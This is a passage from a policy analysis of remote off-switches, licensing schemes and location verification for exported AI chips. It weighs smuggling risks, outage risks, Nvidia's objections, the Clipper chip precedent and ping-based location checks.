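Lawful owners can still keep their chips offline. Many sensitive data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Their staff could list the chips' identity numbers, send the list to the regulator from another computer, and carry the licences back in on a storage device. Petrie's first design could handle this exchange by email. The 2025 version also needs the chips to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, and even that might worry customers who isolate their machines to prevent leaks.

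The command's one advantage is that it can stop a connected chip within seconds, while a one-month licence issued yesterday has almost a month left to run. An exporter could combine the two, but it would then have to persuade buyers to accept two off-switches.

Geofencing gives a buyer some protection against a change of policy in the exporting country, because no official decides whether a particular chip may keep running. The issuer of a licence, however, can decline to renew it for any reason, including one nobody foresaw when the chip was sold. Exporters want this flexibility because a geofence around a friendly country would not disable the chips there if that country turned hostile.

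A geofenced chip also needs a trustworthy way to find its own location. O'Gara and colleagues note that attackers can fake GPS signals. Some newer satellite services authenticate their signals, but using them would probably require installing antennas at the data centre.

Licences work best against smuggling if the issuer ties each renewal to a location check. Otherwise, a dealer who has sent 1,000 chips to China can keep applying for licences as though the chips were still in Malaysia, and pass the licences on to the new owner. Petrie accepted that false applications could keep smuggled chips running, and proposed random inspections, after which the regulator would stop issuing licences for any missing chips.

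Licences are hard to combine with location checks on air-gapped chips. The usual check measures, in milliseconds, how long a chip takes to reply over a network, but a courier carrying the reply on a storage device would take hours. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open question. For now, an exporter that wants proof of location from an air-gapped site would have to send an inspector or require a network connection for the check.

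### How long a licence should last

A shorter licence gives a smuggler less time to use a diverted chip. Suppose each licence lasts for a period *L*, the chip can't renew after it is diverted, and the owner has no spare licences. If the chip is diverted at a random moment, the time left on its current licence is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*, so the average is *L*/2. Dividing that by the chip's useful life gives the average share of that life available to the smuggler. The table assumes a useful life of five years.

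| Licence period | Renewals over five years | Average use left after diversion | Share of five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | About 1,800 | 12 hours | 0.03% |
| One week | About 260 | 3.5 days | 0.2% |
| One month | 60 | About 15 days | 0.8% |
| Three months | 20 | About 6.5 weeks | 2.5% |
| One year | 5 | 6 months | 10% |

O'Gara and colleagues mention a lifespan of about three years for an AI chip. If a chip lasts that long, the shares rise to 1.4% for monthly licences and 17% for yearly ones.

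Even yearly licences would make smuggling unprofitable if users couldn't bypass the lock. Suppose a server costs $300,000 and would sell for $600,000 in China with five years of use ahead of it. If buyers pay in proportion to the use they expect, the same server would fetch about $60,000 halfway through a yearly licence and $5,000 halfway through a monthly one. The real prices would be somewhat higher because a chip's first months are worth more than its last, but the smuggler would still lose most of the purchase price in both cases. Shorter licences matter more when the user doesn't care about resale value, as with a government that has seized a data centre and wants to finish one large training run.

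The average of half a period depends on three assumptions that often won't hold.

Smugglers often move chips soon after delivery, when the first licence has nearly all its time left. These chips would then work for an average of almost a whole licence period after diversion. With yearly licences, that is almost 20% of a five-year life. The issuer could avoid this by making the first licence short and issuing a longer one only after the chips have arrived at the right data centre and passed a check.

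In Petrie's 2024 design, unplugging a chip erases the balance on its meter, so a chip that a smuggler unplugs and ships to China arrives with nothing left on its current licence. Half a licence period is a better estimate of the time left for chips that stay switched on in place, such as those of a lawful buyer who breaks the terms, or for designs that count calendar time.

Spare licences make a larger difference. They survive a loss of power because the chip hasn't started to use them. An owner who has saved 12 monthly licences can run a diverted chip for a year, twice as long as an owner with a single yearly licence could on average. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a secure clock in the chip so that each licence can have an expiry date.

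Any delay in detecting the diversion adds to all of these figures. If an accomplice keeps renewing the licences for six months before an inspection finds the chips missing, the smuggler gets an average of six and a half months of use with monthly licences and a year with yearly ones, or 11% and 20% of a five-year period. Monthly licences are still better, but most of the remaining loss under them comes from the slow inspection.

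Short licences require more effort from lawful owners and leave less time to fix a failed connection before machines stop. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests periods of several days for this reason. Computers can do most of the renewal work, but the volume would be large. One of the paper's calculations assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 licence-checking circuits that each need two licences a day. The issuer would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second.

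### Counting time or work

Measuring a licence in calendar time is the easiest rule to explain to a customer, and it stops owners from saving licences for later. But it requires a clock that keeps running when the chip is unplugged and that the owner can't slow down, which not all existing designs have. Petrie chose clock cycles instead because every AI chip can already count them and they follow running time closely. A user who halves the chip's clock speed makes the licence last twice as long but gets no more work out of that licence.

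A licence can also set a budget of arithmetic operations, which relates more directly to the size of the model someone can train. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but training usually reaches only part of that. At 40%, a budget of 10²¹ operations would last about a month. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue such budgets, so that governments could pause large training runs everywhere.

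That precision adds little to export control, because a smuggled chip is in the wrong hands whatever it computes, and the issuer only needs to decide whether it should run at all. A budget of operations also has to keep up with changes in how developers train models, and it requires an operation meter, which is harder to protect than a clock-cycle counter. Combining meters would make tampering easier to notice, because a low operation count is suspicious on a chip that has drawn full power for a month.

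### Stopping the chip or slowing it

Stopping a chip completely denies a smuggler any use of it, but slowing it to 1% of its speed could still let an honest owner run diagnostics, save unfinished work and load a new licence. The owner of a large cluster would lose the training run in either case, because the chips in a run usually wait for one another at each step, so one slow chip delays them all.

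The remaining 1% is of little use for training a leading model but might be enough to run a small finished one, so how much it matters depends on which use the exporter is worried about. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version that slows only one function, such as transfers to memory. A chip that still partly works after its licence expires would probably be easier to sell to buyers who fear a mistaken shutdown.

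### Firmware or new silicon

In a sceptical review of the RAND and CNAS proposals, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) compared them to the digital locks on films and music. He noted that firmware is cheap and a chipmaker can revise it, but one flaw could unlock every chip that runs it. Circuits are harder to defeat but cost more, take up space that could hold processing cores, and are difficult to change after manufacture.

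Petrie's 2025 design aims for the strength of hardware while taking up little space. The chip contains up to 10,000 small "security blocks", each of which does a simple but necessary task. One block might route packets of data, sending them left if the first digit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. Each block has an allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on. To refill it, the block generates a random number, and the issuer signs a licence for that number. Without an allowance, the block doesn't work and the chip's calculations go wrong.

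An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without disrupting the work they do. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie acknowledged that fitting thousands of blocks into a chip could still complicate its layout.

The 2025 design also fixes the issuer's public key in the circuit at the factory, so nobody can replace the issuer by changing the firmware. However, governments couldn't later transfer responsibility for issuing licences to a new body without keeping the old private key in use. If the key were stored in firmware instead, the chipmaker could change the issuer with an update, but this would give the chipmaker the final say over who controls the chips.

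Prototypes are scarce for both approaches. Fist (2024) cited a November 2023 demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to prevent unauthorised use of an AI model. The technique is related, but it locked only the model, and the processor could still do other work.

### One key holder or several

Whoever holds the private key can disable every licensed chip by not issuing new licences. Petrie thought a regulator should hold the key, because a chipmaker might avoid refusing licences to its own customers for fear of bad publicity. The chipmaker could still deliver the licences through its existing servers. CNAS would allow either a regulator or the chipmaker to issue licences.

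Several organisations could also share control, with the chip accepting a licence only if enough of them have signed it. Petrie gave the example of two-thirds of the approved regulators. Sharing control protects against theft, because a thief with one key couldn't issue licences, and it also determines who can turn the chips off.

The arithmetic is easy to get backwards. Suppose there are *n* key holders and a licence needs *k* signatures. To stop the chips, enough holders must refuse that fewer than *k* remain, which takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Imagine that the United States, the buyer's government and a third country each hold a key:

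- If a licence needs all three signatures, any one of the three can stop the chips. Requiring more consent has created more off-switches.
- If it needs two, the United States must persuade the third country to refuse as well. The buyer's government and the third country can together keep the chips running against American wishes.
- If it needs only one, the buyer's government can renew the licences by itself, and the switch is useless if that government turns hostile.

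The two-out-of-three rule is the only one of these that gives the buyer some protection and the exporter some power. It works only if both sides trust the third country to judge disputes fairly. Ansari describes proposals in which all or most of a group of governments would have to approve, and calls shared control of training runs "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype, or settled who should hold the keys or what happens when a key holder fails to respond. Under a licence, a failure to respond has the same effect as a refusal.

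Sharing the licence keys isn't enough if one company can still change the firmware that checks licences, because it could issue a version that accepts different signatures. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to the mechanism unless several countries have agreed to it. A buyer told that control is shared should therefore also ask who holds the firmware key.

### How soon chips could have it

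Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months, a sturdier version about six, and deployment up to a year. Petrie argued that the change should be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some GPUs in 2021, because the chip doesn't have to detect what kind of work it is doing. Petrie made these estimates without access to Nvidia's designs, and they cover only engineering time, not the time needed to pass laws, set up an office to issue licences, and hold talks with buyers.

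Hardened hardware would take longer. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years, assuming that leading chip companies committed to the work. If they began at the end of 2026, the first chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. If the new chips then took four years to spread, the timetable would extend to between 2032 and 2034.

Market growth might shorten that last stage. Petrie cites research showing that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that pace continued and every new chip needed a licence, the older chips that don't need one would provide a quarter of the total after 20 months and about 6% after 40.

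Petrie and CNAS both recommend starting with firmware. A regulator could use the same licence format for both versions, so it would only have to build the system for issuing licences once. CNAS suggests trying early firmware on exports already planned for countries with a high risk of diversion. Its plan would then add features that make tampering visible to an inspector, and later ones that resist tampering without inspections.

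For chips already sold, the owner has to install the update. Petrie suggested that governments make it compulsory where they have the power. Elsewhere, the United States could favour owners who have updated their chips when deciding on applications to buy more, or the chipmaker could make the update a condition of the warranty. Owners would prove by attestation that they had installed the new firmware and blocked the old. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, doesn't offer attestation for Hopper chips, but the hardware may not be the reason. Ansari reports that the H100, a Hopper chip, can produce signed attestation reports through its confidential-computing feature.

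These incentives would work best on owners who expect to buy more chips or need repairs. Once they installed the firmware, the rollback protection would make the change permanent, and anyone who later stole or bought the chip would also need a licence. Someone who holds smuggled chips has no reason to install the firmware. Chips in China running old firmware would keep working until they wore out.

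## Testing how an off-switch can fail or be misused

An off-switch can fail to stop a diverted chip because of fraud, a stolen key or tampering. It can also stop a lawful chip because of an attack, a fault, an outage at the licence issuer or a political decision. Guarding against both is hard because many protections against smugglers add to the risk for lawful owners. A one-day licence, for example, is nearly useless to a smuggler, but a lawful owner's chips could stop during even a short outage at the issuer.

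### How a diverted chip could keep running

Fraud is probably the easiest way around the lock, because nobody has to break it. If the issuer is deceived about where the chips are, it will sign genuine licences for them, and stronger cryptography cannot prevent this. The strength of the lock matters only once location checks or inspections can catch false applications.

A stolen signing key would do more damage, since the thief could make unlimited valid licences for every chip that accepts the key. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in certified hardware security modules, devices that protect a key and sign with it internally. The issuer could also use a different key for each batch of chips, so that one theft wouldn't unlock them all. The chipmaker's firmware key needs the same care. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) warned that someone could steal that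 key or get an employee to introduce a backdoor.

A shared flaw in the licensing software could be as useful to a smuggler as a stolen key, so Rohlf argued that the software would have to be nearly perfect. Similar technology has a mixed record. Ansari lists several attacks that researchers found on SGX, the protected area inside some Intel processors, but CNAS had pointed to the iPhone's security chip, which has largely resisted attack. Rohlf accepted that example but expected a government that wanted AI chips to spend far more on an attack than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

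Lawful owners would install a fix for a flawed release, but smugglers would keep running the flawed version. Petrie acknowledged that a single flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips that are never updated past it. Refusing to license those chips would not stop them if the flaw let them run without a licence.

Physical tampering threatens the whole scheme less than a shared software flaw does, because an attacker has to repeat it on each chip. Petrie's goal for the 2025 design was to stop a secret project with about $1 billion, or up to $100,000 a chip, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* values the 140,000 chips in CNAS's smuggling estimate at $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. A lock that met Petrie's goal would cost more to break than the chips were worth. By contrast, if a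 team spent $10 million finding a shared software flaw and used it on 10,000 chips, the cost would be only $1,000 a chip.

The likely method also depends on the attacker. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid the rules to look mainly for weaknesses in firmware and software. Well-funded private groups could also attack the circuits with commercially available equipment. Governments with specialist laboratories could alter individual chips, though altering thousands would make little economic sense even for them. Ansari is more worried that a government might tamper with the design or the factory, which would affect a whole production run. To address this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

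Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each of Petrie's security blocks once designers add protection against electrical attacks. Even if each block needed twice as many, 10,000 blocks would use only about 1% of an H100's transistors. The extra design work is probably a bigger obstacle than the space on the chip.

A chip doesn't have to resist every attack if tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find. CNAS (2024) thought this could be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible, and Ansari compares it to the way international inspectors monitor nuclear material. Such traces would deter a buyer in Malaysia who expects inspectors to visit, but not one in China.

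### How a lawful chip could stop

Petrie's design makes an attacker defeat most of the security blocks, which also means an honest owner needs nearly all of them to work. Since the blocks would take up so little of the chip, ordinary faults in them should add little to the normal rate of breakdowns.

A fault that every chip shares would be much worse. For example, a firmware update that wrongly rejected valid licences could stop chips in dozens of countries within days. Petrie accepts that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, and would rely on the testing that chipmakers already do for other ready-made circuits. If a flaw in the circuits still got through, the chipmaker might have no way to repair it. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) reports that this is part of Nvidia's case, because users can switch off optional software and companies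 can patch it, but hard-wired controls allow neither.

Petrie's 2025 design poses another risk to honest owners. If only a few of a chip's security blocks lapsed, the chip might produce wrong answers for a while instead of stopping cleanly. An owner would want it to shut down in an orderly way before that could happen.

Protections against tampering can also go off by mistake. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip compares several meters and throws away the rest of its licence if they disagree, so a faulty sensor could stop an honest owner's chip. A false alarm would be more expensive in another design that Ansari describes, because the chip can permanently disable itself by burning out its own fuses when it detects an intrusion.

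Location checks add another source of error if the issuer requires one for each renewal. A slow reply makes a chip's position less certain, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the chip is in a forbidden location if they can't rule it out. This is sensible when dealing with smugglers, but a congested network can also slow replies from a lawful data centre, as could an attacker who floods the timing servers with traffic. O'Gara and colleagues list reducing such false alarms as an open research question.

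The effects of an attack on the issuer depend on the kind of switch. If chips obey a stop command, someone who steals the command key can shut down lawful chips immediately, whereas a stolen licence key is mainly useful for keeping chips running. To stop lawful chips that need licences, an attacker would have to keep new licences from reaching them, for instance by disrupting the issuer's network or destroying its keys. Petrie notes that losing every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup must also be protected from theft.

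None of these precautions helps if an authorised official refuses a licence for political reasons, because the switch would be working as its designers intended. Ansari calls remote disablement "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many countries will find unacceptable, and contrasts it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with governments' consent but can't shut down their reactors remotely.

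### What a three-day outage would stop

Suppose a country has 100,000 lawful chips on 30-day licences, with expiry dates spread evenly over the month, and each chip renews only when its licence runs out. About 3,333 licences expire each day. If the issuer cannot renew licences for three days, about 10,000 chips, or a tenth of the fleet, will stop working.

The stopped chips wait a day and a half on average, which adds up to 15,000 chip-days, or only 0.5% of the fleet's work for the month. But the chips in a training run usually have to wait for one another, so it would be better to give every chip in a cluster the same expiry date than to spread the dates out. With a shared date, the outage would have a 10% chance of stopping the whole cluster. With independent dates, each chip would have a 90% chance of getting through the outage, but the chance that all eight chips in a server would do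 so is 0.9 to the power of 8, or 43%, and a run on 1,000 chips would almost certainly lose some of them.

If chips renew their licences ten days early and the new licence is added to the time left on the old one, every chip has at least ten days left when the issuer fails, so a three-day outage stops none of them. But diverted chips also get the extra ten days. They would run for 10 to 40 days after renewal became impossible, instead of 0 to 30, which raises the average from 15 days to 25, or from 0.8% to 1.4% of a five-year life.

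| Licence length | When the chip renews | Fleet stopped by a three-day outage | Average use left after diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | At expiry | 100% | 12 hours |
| 7 days | At expiry | 43% | 3.5 days |
| 7 days | 10 days early | 0% | 13.5 days |
| 30 days | At expiry | 10% | 15 days |
| 30 days | 10 days early | 0% | 25 days |

Unlike monthly licences renewed at expiry, weekly licences with a ten-day reserve stop no lawful chips in a three-day outage. They also leave a smuggler slightly less time, but they require about 52 renewals a year instead of 12. The issuer would also have to let owners hold one or two spare licences but prevent them from saving up a year's supply.

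A ten-day grace period after expiry would give the same figures as renewing ten days early, since a smuggler would get the grace period as well. But early renewal shows the owner that something is wrong while the chips are still running at full speed. The owner then has ten days to appeal if the issuer has mistaken a lawful data centre for a smuggler, or to save work and move it elsewhere if the issuer has deliberately refused renewal.

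The reserve may not survive a power cut. In the main version of Petrie's 2025 design, every restart requires licences that match fresh random numbers, so an owner can't keep one ready in advance. If a data centre lost power while the issuer was down, its chips would stay disabled until the issuer recovered, however early the owner had renewed. Petrie proposes satellite links or couriers as backups, but these would help only if the connection had failed, not if the issuer were unable to sign licences.

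### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia published its fullest argument against kill switches in a post in August 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, chief security officer David Reber Jr. wrote the post, and Nvidia released it in English and Chinese a week after Chinese regulators summoned the company. Reber was addressing worried Chinese customers and American lawmakers who were considering new controls.

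Reber mainly argued that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, because anyone who steals it or finds a flaw in it could gain power over every chip that has it. Nvidia prefers "defense in depth", which uses several layers of protection so that one weakness doesn't bring down a whole system. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious weaknesses in computer processors, companies and governments worked together to remove the risk, whereas a kill switch, Reber argued, would put a weakness into the chip on purpose.

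This is a strong argument against a stop command controlled by one key. It is weaker against licences, because an attacker would have to block renewals until the owners' reserves ran out. Nvidia's chips also already depend on a central secret, the key that signs their firmware. A licensing scheme would add a second such secret and a service that must never be down for long.

Reber also listed uses of Nvidia's GPUs, including CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers and radar systems that track aircraft, implying that an off-switch that was hacked or triggered by mistake could endanger lives. Lawmakers could avoid much of this danger by limiting the rule to data-centre chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks, say it has this limit and excludes consumer hardware and chips inside other equipment.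 However, Tom's Hardware reported that the bill's language covered some high-end consumer GPUs, so buyers would need to read the definitions closely.

An exemption for scanners would not protect a hospital that sends its scans to an AI model in a data centre. The issuer knows the chips' identity numbers but not directly which patients depend on them, and the same chips may serve a hospital and a games company on the same day. Exempting every data centre that claims to have medical customers would also make it easy for smugglers to get an exemption by lying. A longer reserve for such sites would probably be better than a full exemption. With a 60-day reserve, a hospital's provider could keep running through most conceivable outages, and the chips would still stop eventually if someone diverted them.

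Reber compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. The objection is to the seller having this authority, so neither better engineering nor a contract clause can resolve it.

Like Nvidia, some supporters of tighter controls oppose kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, wrote that it doesn't want backdoors, kill switches or spyware in chips.

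### What happened to the Clipper chip

Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government announced in April 1993. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes the episode from inside the telephone company AT&T, where Blaze was a researcher at the time. Clipper scrambled calls and data to keep out eavesdroppers, but the government kept a copy of each chip's secret key, with each half held by a different agency. The chip sent an extra packet of data at the start of a conversation. Investigators who had intercepted the conversation could unscramble it using that packet and both halves of the key.

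Strong encryption normally needed an arms-export licence, but the government offered to let companies sell products with Clipper abroad freely. CNAS has suggested a similar trade, in which chipmakers would get better access to export markets in return for security features. Few companies took up the government's offer in 1993. AT&T was the only one to bring out a full product, a telephone attachment that cost more than $1,000, and it did so after the government had agreed to buy a large number.

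In 1994 Blaze found a flaw in the part of the chip meant to guarantee the government's access. The chip's check on the extra packet was so weak that a user could pass it with a packet that was useless to investigators and still use the strong encryption. The story reached the front page of the *New York Times*. By the end of the decade the government had abandoned the approach and relaxed its export rules for encryption.

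The flaw Blaze discovered in Clipper let users evade government access to their messages, but it didn't let anyone read them. NIST, the US standards agency, made the same point in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* by quoting Blaze's draft. The discovery therefore doesn't support Nvidia's claim that Clipper's flaws prove built-in access can be turned against users. An equivalent flaw in an off-switch would let a diverted chip keep running after its licence had expired.

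That makes Clipper a warning for supporters of off-switches, though for a different reason from the one Nvidia gave. The National Security Agency had helped to design the system, yet one outside researcher with ordinary access to the hardware found a way round it. NIST was reassured because the technique took about 28 minutes, too long to wait before a phone call, but that delay would matter little to someone who expects to use a smuggled chip for years.

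Central secrets are a danger in both cases. Blaze thought that the government's growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target, however good the chip was. A licence issuer would have far fewer keys to protect, because one signing key can serve a whole batch of chips, but losing one would matter more.

Someone who stole Clipper keys could have listened in secret, and nothing could have made those conversations private again. When a chip stops, by contrast, its owner notices at once and can usually restart it after the issuer has fixed the problem, although a hospital can't recover the hours it lost. An off-switch doesn't need to read the owner's data, but Petrie includes secret data leaks among the abuses that the security blocks must be designed to prevent, so a cautious buyer would want proof that the blocks prevent them.

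Clipper also failed for a commercial reason that applies less to AI chips. It required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free, so customers could buy a cheaper product without the government's key. A buyer who dislikes a licensed AI chip has fewer good alternatives.

Blaze also asked whether the police had needed Clipper. In 2010, investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 legal wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They had found other ways to reach the information, often on the suspects' own computers. The same question applies to an off-switch, at least in friendly countries, where inspections and customer checks can achieve much of what it would.

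### Which safeguards people have built

Designers can answer most of these objections with safeguards. Companies already use some of these safeguards for other purposes, but nobody has tested the full set on an exported AI chip.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and rollback protection | Altered or outdated firmware | In use on the H100, though for cloud security |
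| Secure modules for signing keys | Key theft | Certified products exist |
| Inspections | Fraud and physical tampering | Possible now where inspectors have access |
| Open security processor | Hidden functions | Open designs exist, but not for licensing AI chips |
| Several key holders | Theft and political misuse | No prototype for AI chips |
| Slowdown to 1% | Total loss of an honest owner's chip | Proposal only |
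| Early renewal or a grace period | Shutdown during an outage | Proposal only |
| Exemptions from an off-switch | Harm to essential services | Proposal only |

Ansari, citing RAND, notes that the H100's existing protections were meant for cloud data centres where several customers share the machines. They don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack, which is a risk with smuggled chips because the attacker owns the building, the server and the chip.

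*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes open-source hardware that outsiders can audit, unlike Clipper, whose cipher was secret until 1998. The paper is mainly about letting developers prove how they use their chips, but an open design would also help a buyer look for hidden functions in an off-switch. Publishing the design would help attackers look for flaws too, though this may add little risk, since Rohlf expects hostile governments to extract the firmware or try to steal the source code anyway. The buyer would still need to take some of the delivered chips apart to check that they match the published design.

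*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes licences signed by any, most or all of a group of governments. The choice affects how often licensing is down as well as how power is shared. Suppose three governments hold keys and each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. Licensing that relied on just one of them would be down for about 3.7 days a year. If all three had to sign, it would be down for about 11 days a year, and if any two were enough, for less than three hours. The two-out-of-three rule is therefore far more reliable than a single issuer, and it also offers the fairest division of power between buyer and exporter.

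This will reassure people only if the key holders are independent. Clipper divided its keys between two agencies, but both held them for the US government. Sharing control over firmware updates also has a drawback, because a government that found a way around the lock could refuse to approve the repair and keep using its chips without limits.

Slowing a chip to 1% of its normal speed protects the owner's data better than it protects a service running on the chip. A model that normally reads a scan in two seconds would take more than three minutes, and a busy hospital would soon have a backlog it couldn't clear. Slowing chips to 50% would keep many services going, but it would also leave a smuggler with half of each chip's speed. The issuer could slow the chips in stages, starting gently and reaching 1% after a few weeks, to give owners a grace period with a visible warning.

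Petrie suggested having independent researchers attack the licensing system before anyone relies on it, then running a bug bounty that pays people who find and privately report flaws. Chipmakers could fund the rewards, which would give them a reason to build the system well. Governments could also relax export controls on the chips if nobody found a serious bug.

A bounty would mostly test whether a diverted chip can keep running. To learn how lawful chips might stop, an issuer would have to run drills with volunteer data centres in which it shuts down its own service for three days, rejects some valid applications on purpose, and cuts the power to a cluster while the service is down. A chipmaker could run these drills with a few hundred of its own chips before asking a foreign customer to accept chips with an off-switch.

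## Choosing location checks instead of an off-switch

US policy is moving towards checking where exported chips are, without any power to disable them. This avoids most of the dangers of an off-switch. If a location check goes wrong, a lawful data centre may have to answer questions or let an inspector in, but its machines keep working. Someone who hacked the servers behind the check could falsify the results but couldn't shut down any chips. But a smuggled chip in China also keeps working, so the value of a check depends on what officials do with the result.

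### What a timed reply can prove

Most researchers favour a location check that times a "ping", an exchange of signed messages between a chip and a server at a known place, called a landmark. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and the signal travels *v* kilometres per millisecond, the chip is at most *v* × *t* / 2 kilometres from the landmark.

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Light covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre-optic cable, which reduces the limit to 1,000 kilometres if the signal went by fibre. Nearly all internet traffic uses fibre, but a well-funded smuggler could send the signal part of the way by microwave radio, which is almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so a cautious regulator would use the 1,500-kilometre limit.

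Suppose a chip in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur replies to a landmark in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, within 10 milliseconds. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The chip therefore can't be in China, though it could be in Thailand or Indonesia.

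In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, treats confirming that a chip is not in a forbidden country as separate from, and easier than, finding out where it is. IAPS thought that chipmakers should probably add the ability to rule out countries as soon as possible, but that finding a chip's location more generally still had unsolved problems.

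Even confirming that a chip is outside China is difficult near the border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond, which leaves the chip almost no time to sign it. This matters because Vietnam was one of the transshipment routes that C4ADS found.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Delays make the chip look farther away, so they don't help a smuggler pass a check that only tests whether the chip is close enough. If the regulator instead estimates the chip's position from several landmarks, a smuggler can shift the estimate by delaying some replies more than others. Regulators could narrow the area where the chip might be by assuming that replies travel at ordinary internet speeds, but IAPS warned that an owner could beat those speeds with "dark fibre", spare cable that carries no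 other traffic.

More precise ways of finding a chip exist, but they are easier to fake. The figures below are from IAPS.

| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chip reports its own position, using GPS or a similar system | 3 to 100 metres | A cheat can fake GPS signals for about $200, and reception indoors is poor |
| The chip reports nearby phone masts or wifi routers | 50 to 500 metres in most cities | The networks are insecure, and the chip usually needs an antenna |
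| Landmarks time the chip's replies | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | The result is coarse, and someone has to run secure landmarks in many places |

Timed replies also probably need no new hardware. A speaker in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* described a chip whose security processor would take the measurements at every startup. The speaker thought this would be enough for the chip to distinguish North America from north-east Asia.

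### What to do about chips that don't reply

A smuggler can avoid failing a location check by keeping the chip offline so that it never responds. IAPS counted silence itself as a warning sign, particularly if the chip had responded before. But lawful chips also stop responding, and they far outnumber smuggled ones.

Suppose smugglers hold 10,000 of 1 million exported chips and keep them all offline, while repairs and network faults stop 2% of the lawful chips from replying at any given time. Then 19,800 lawful chips would be silent, making up about two-thirds of all silent chips. If 95% of those lawful chips were back online within a month, 990 would still be silent, and about nine in ten of the chips that remained silent would be smuggled. A regulator who waited a month would therefore have a much more accurate list of suspect chips, but the smugglers would have had another month to hide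 the evidence.

The list would show each chip's last confirmed position and registered owner, but not where the chip is now, so officials would have to visit the owner or examine the owner's records. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described BIS's resources as extremely constrained, so a system that produced thousands of leads could easily exceed the bureau's capacity to investigate them.

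### CSET's case for pings backed by inspections

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares the main ways of locating chips. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. It judged each method on four criteria:

- **Verifiability:** whether anyone can confirm the result.
- **Accuracy:** how closely the method locates the chip.
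- **Security:** how well it resists cheating.
- **Repeatability:** whether regulators can keep using it on the same chip.

CSET concluded that the best system would use pings to check chips routinely and physical inspections to investigate leads. It found pings more robust than other electronic ways of locating a chip, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections or mail-in inspections. CNAS had proposed a form of mail-in inspection in 2023, in which owners would post randomly selected chips to BIS.

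According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET put the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is accurate enough to show that a chip isn't in Shenzhen, but not to distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia, where export conditions may differ.

On cost, CSET said only that location verification would be "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had been more optimistic, estimating that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over a million chips, that is less than $1 per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

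The two assessments differ partly because CSET's preferred system includes inspections. CNAS estimated that handling 30,000 inspections a year would cost $10 million to $12 million annually, or at least $40 million over four years. On these figures, following up leads could cost 40 times as much as the pings that produced them. CSET still found pings more cost-effective than physical inspections, with an advantage that grows as more chips enter use, because inspecting another 100,000 chips takes more inspectors while pinging them costs little.

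CSET expected location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warned that they had significant shortcomings that reduced their value and had received too little attention. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* goes further, arguing that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This criticism is correct about rented chips, which pass a location check whoever the customer is. It is much weaker for smuggled chips, because a restricted chip in Shenzhen is a problem however it is used.

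If policymakers go ahead, CSET recommends first letting each responsible company choose its own method. After a testing period, BIS could require the methods that worked best or keep the choice open. This would avoid writing an untested technology into law, though smugglers could exploit the weakest method in the meantime.

CSET also wants one organisation to remain responsible for each chip, even if the chip changes owners several times. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. If the duty passed to each new owner, a shell company that bought chips to smuggle them would be responsible for reporting their location.

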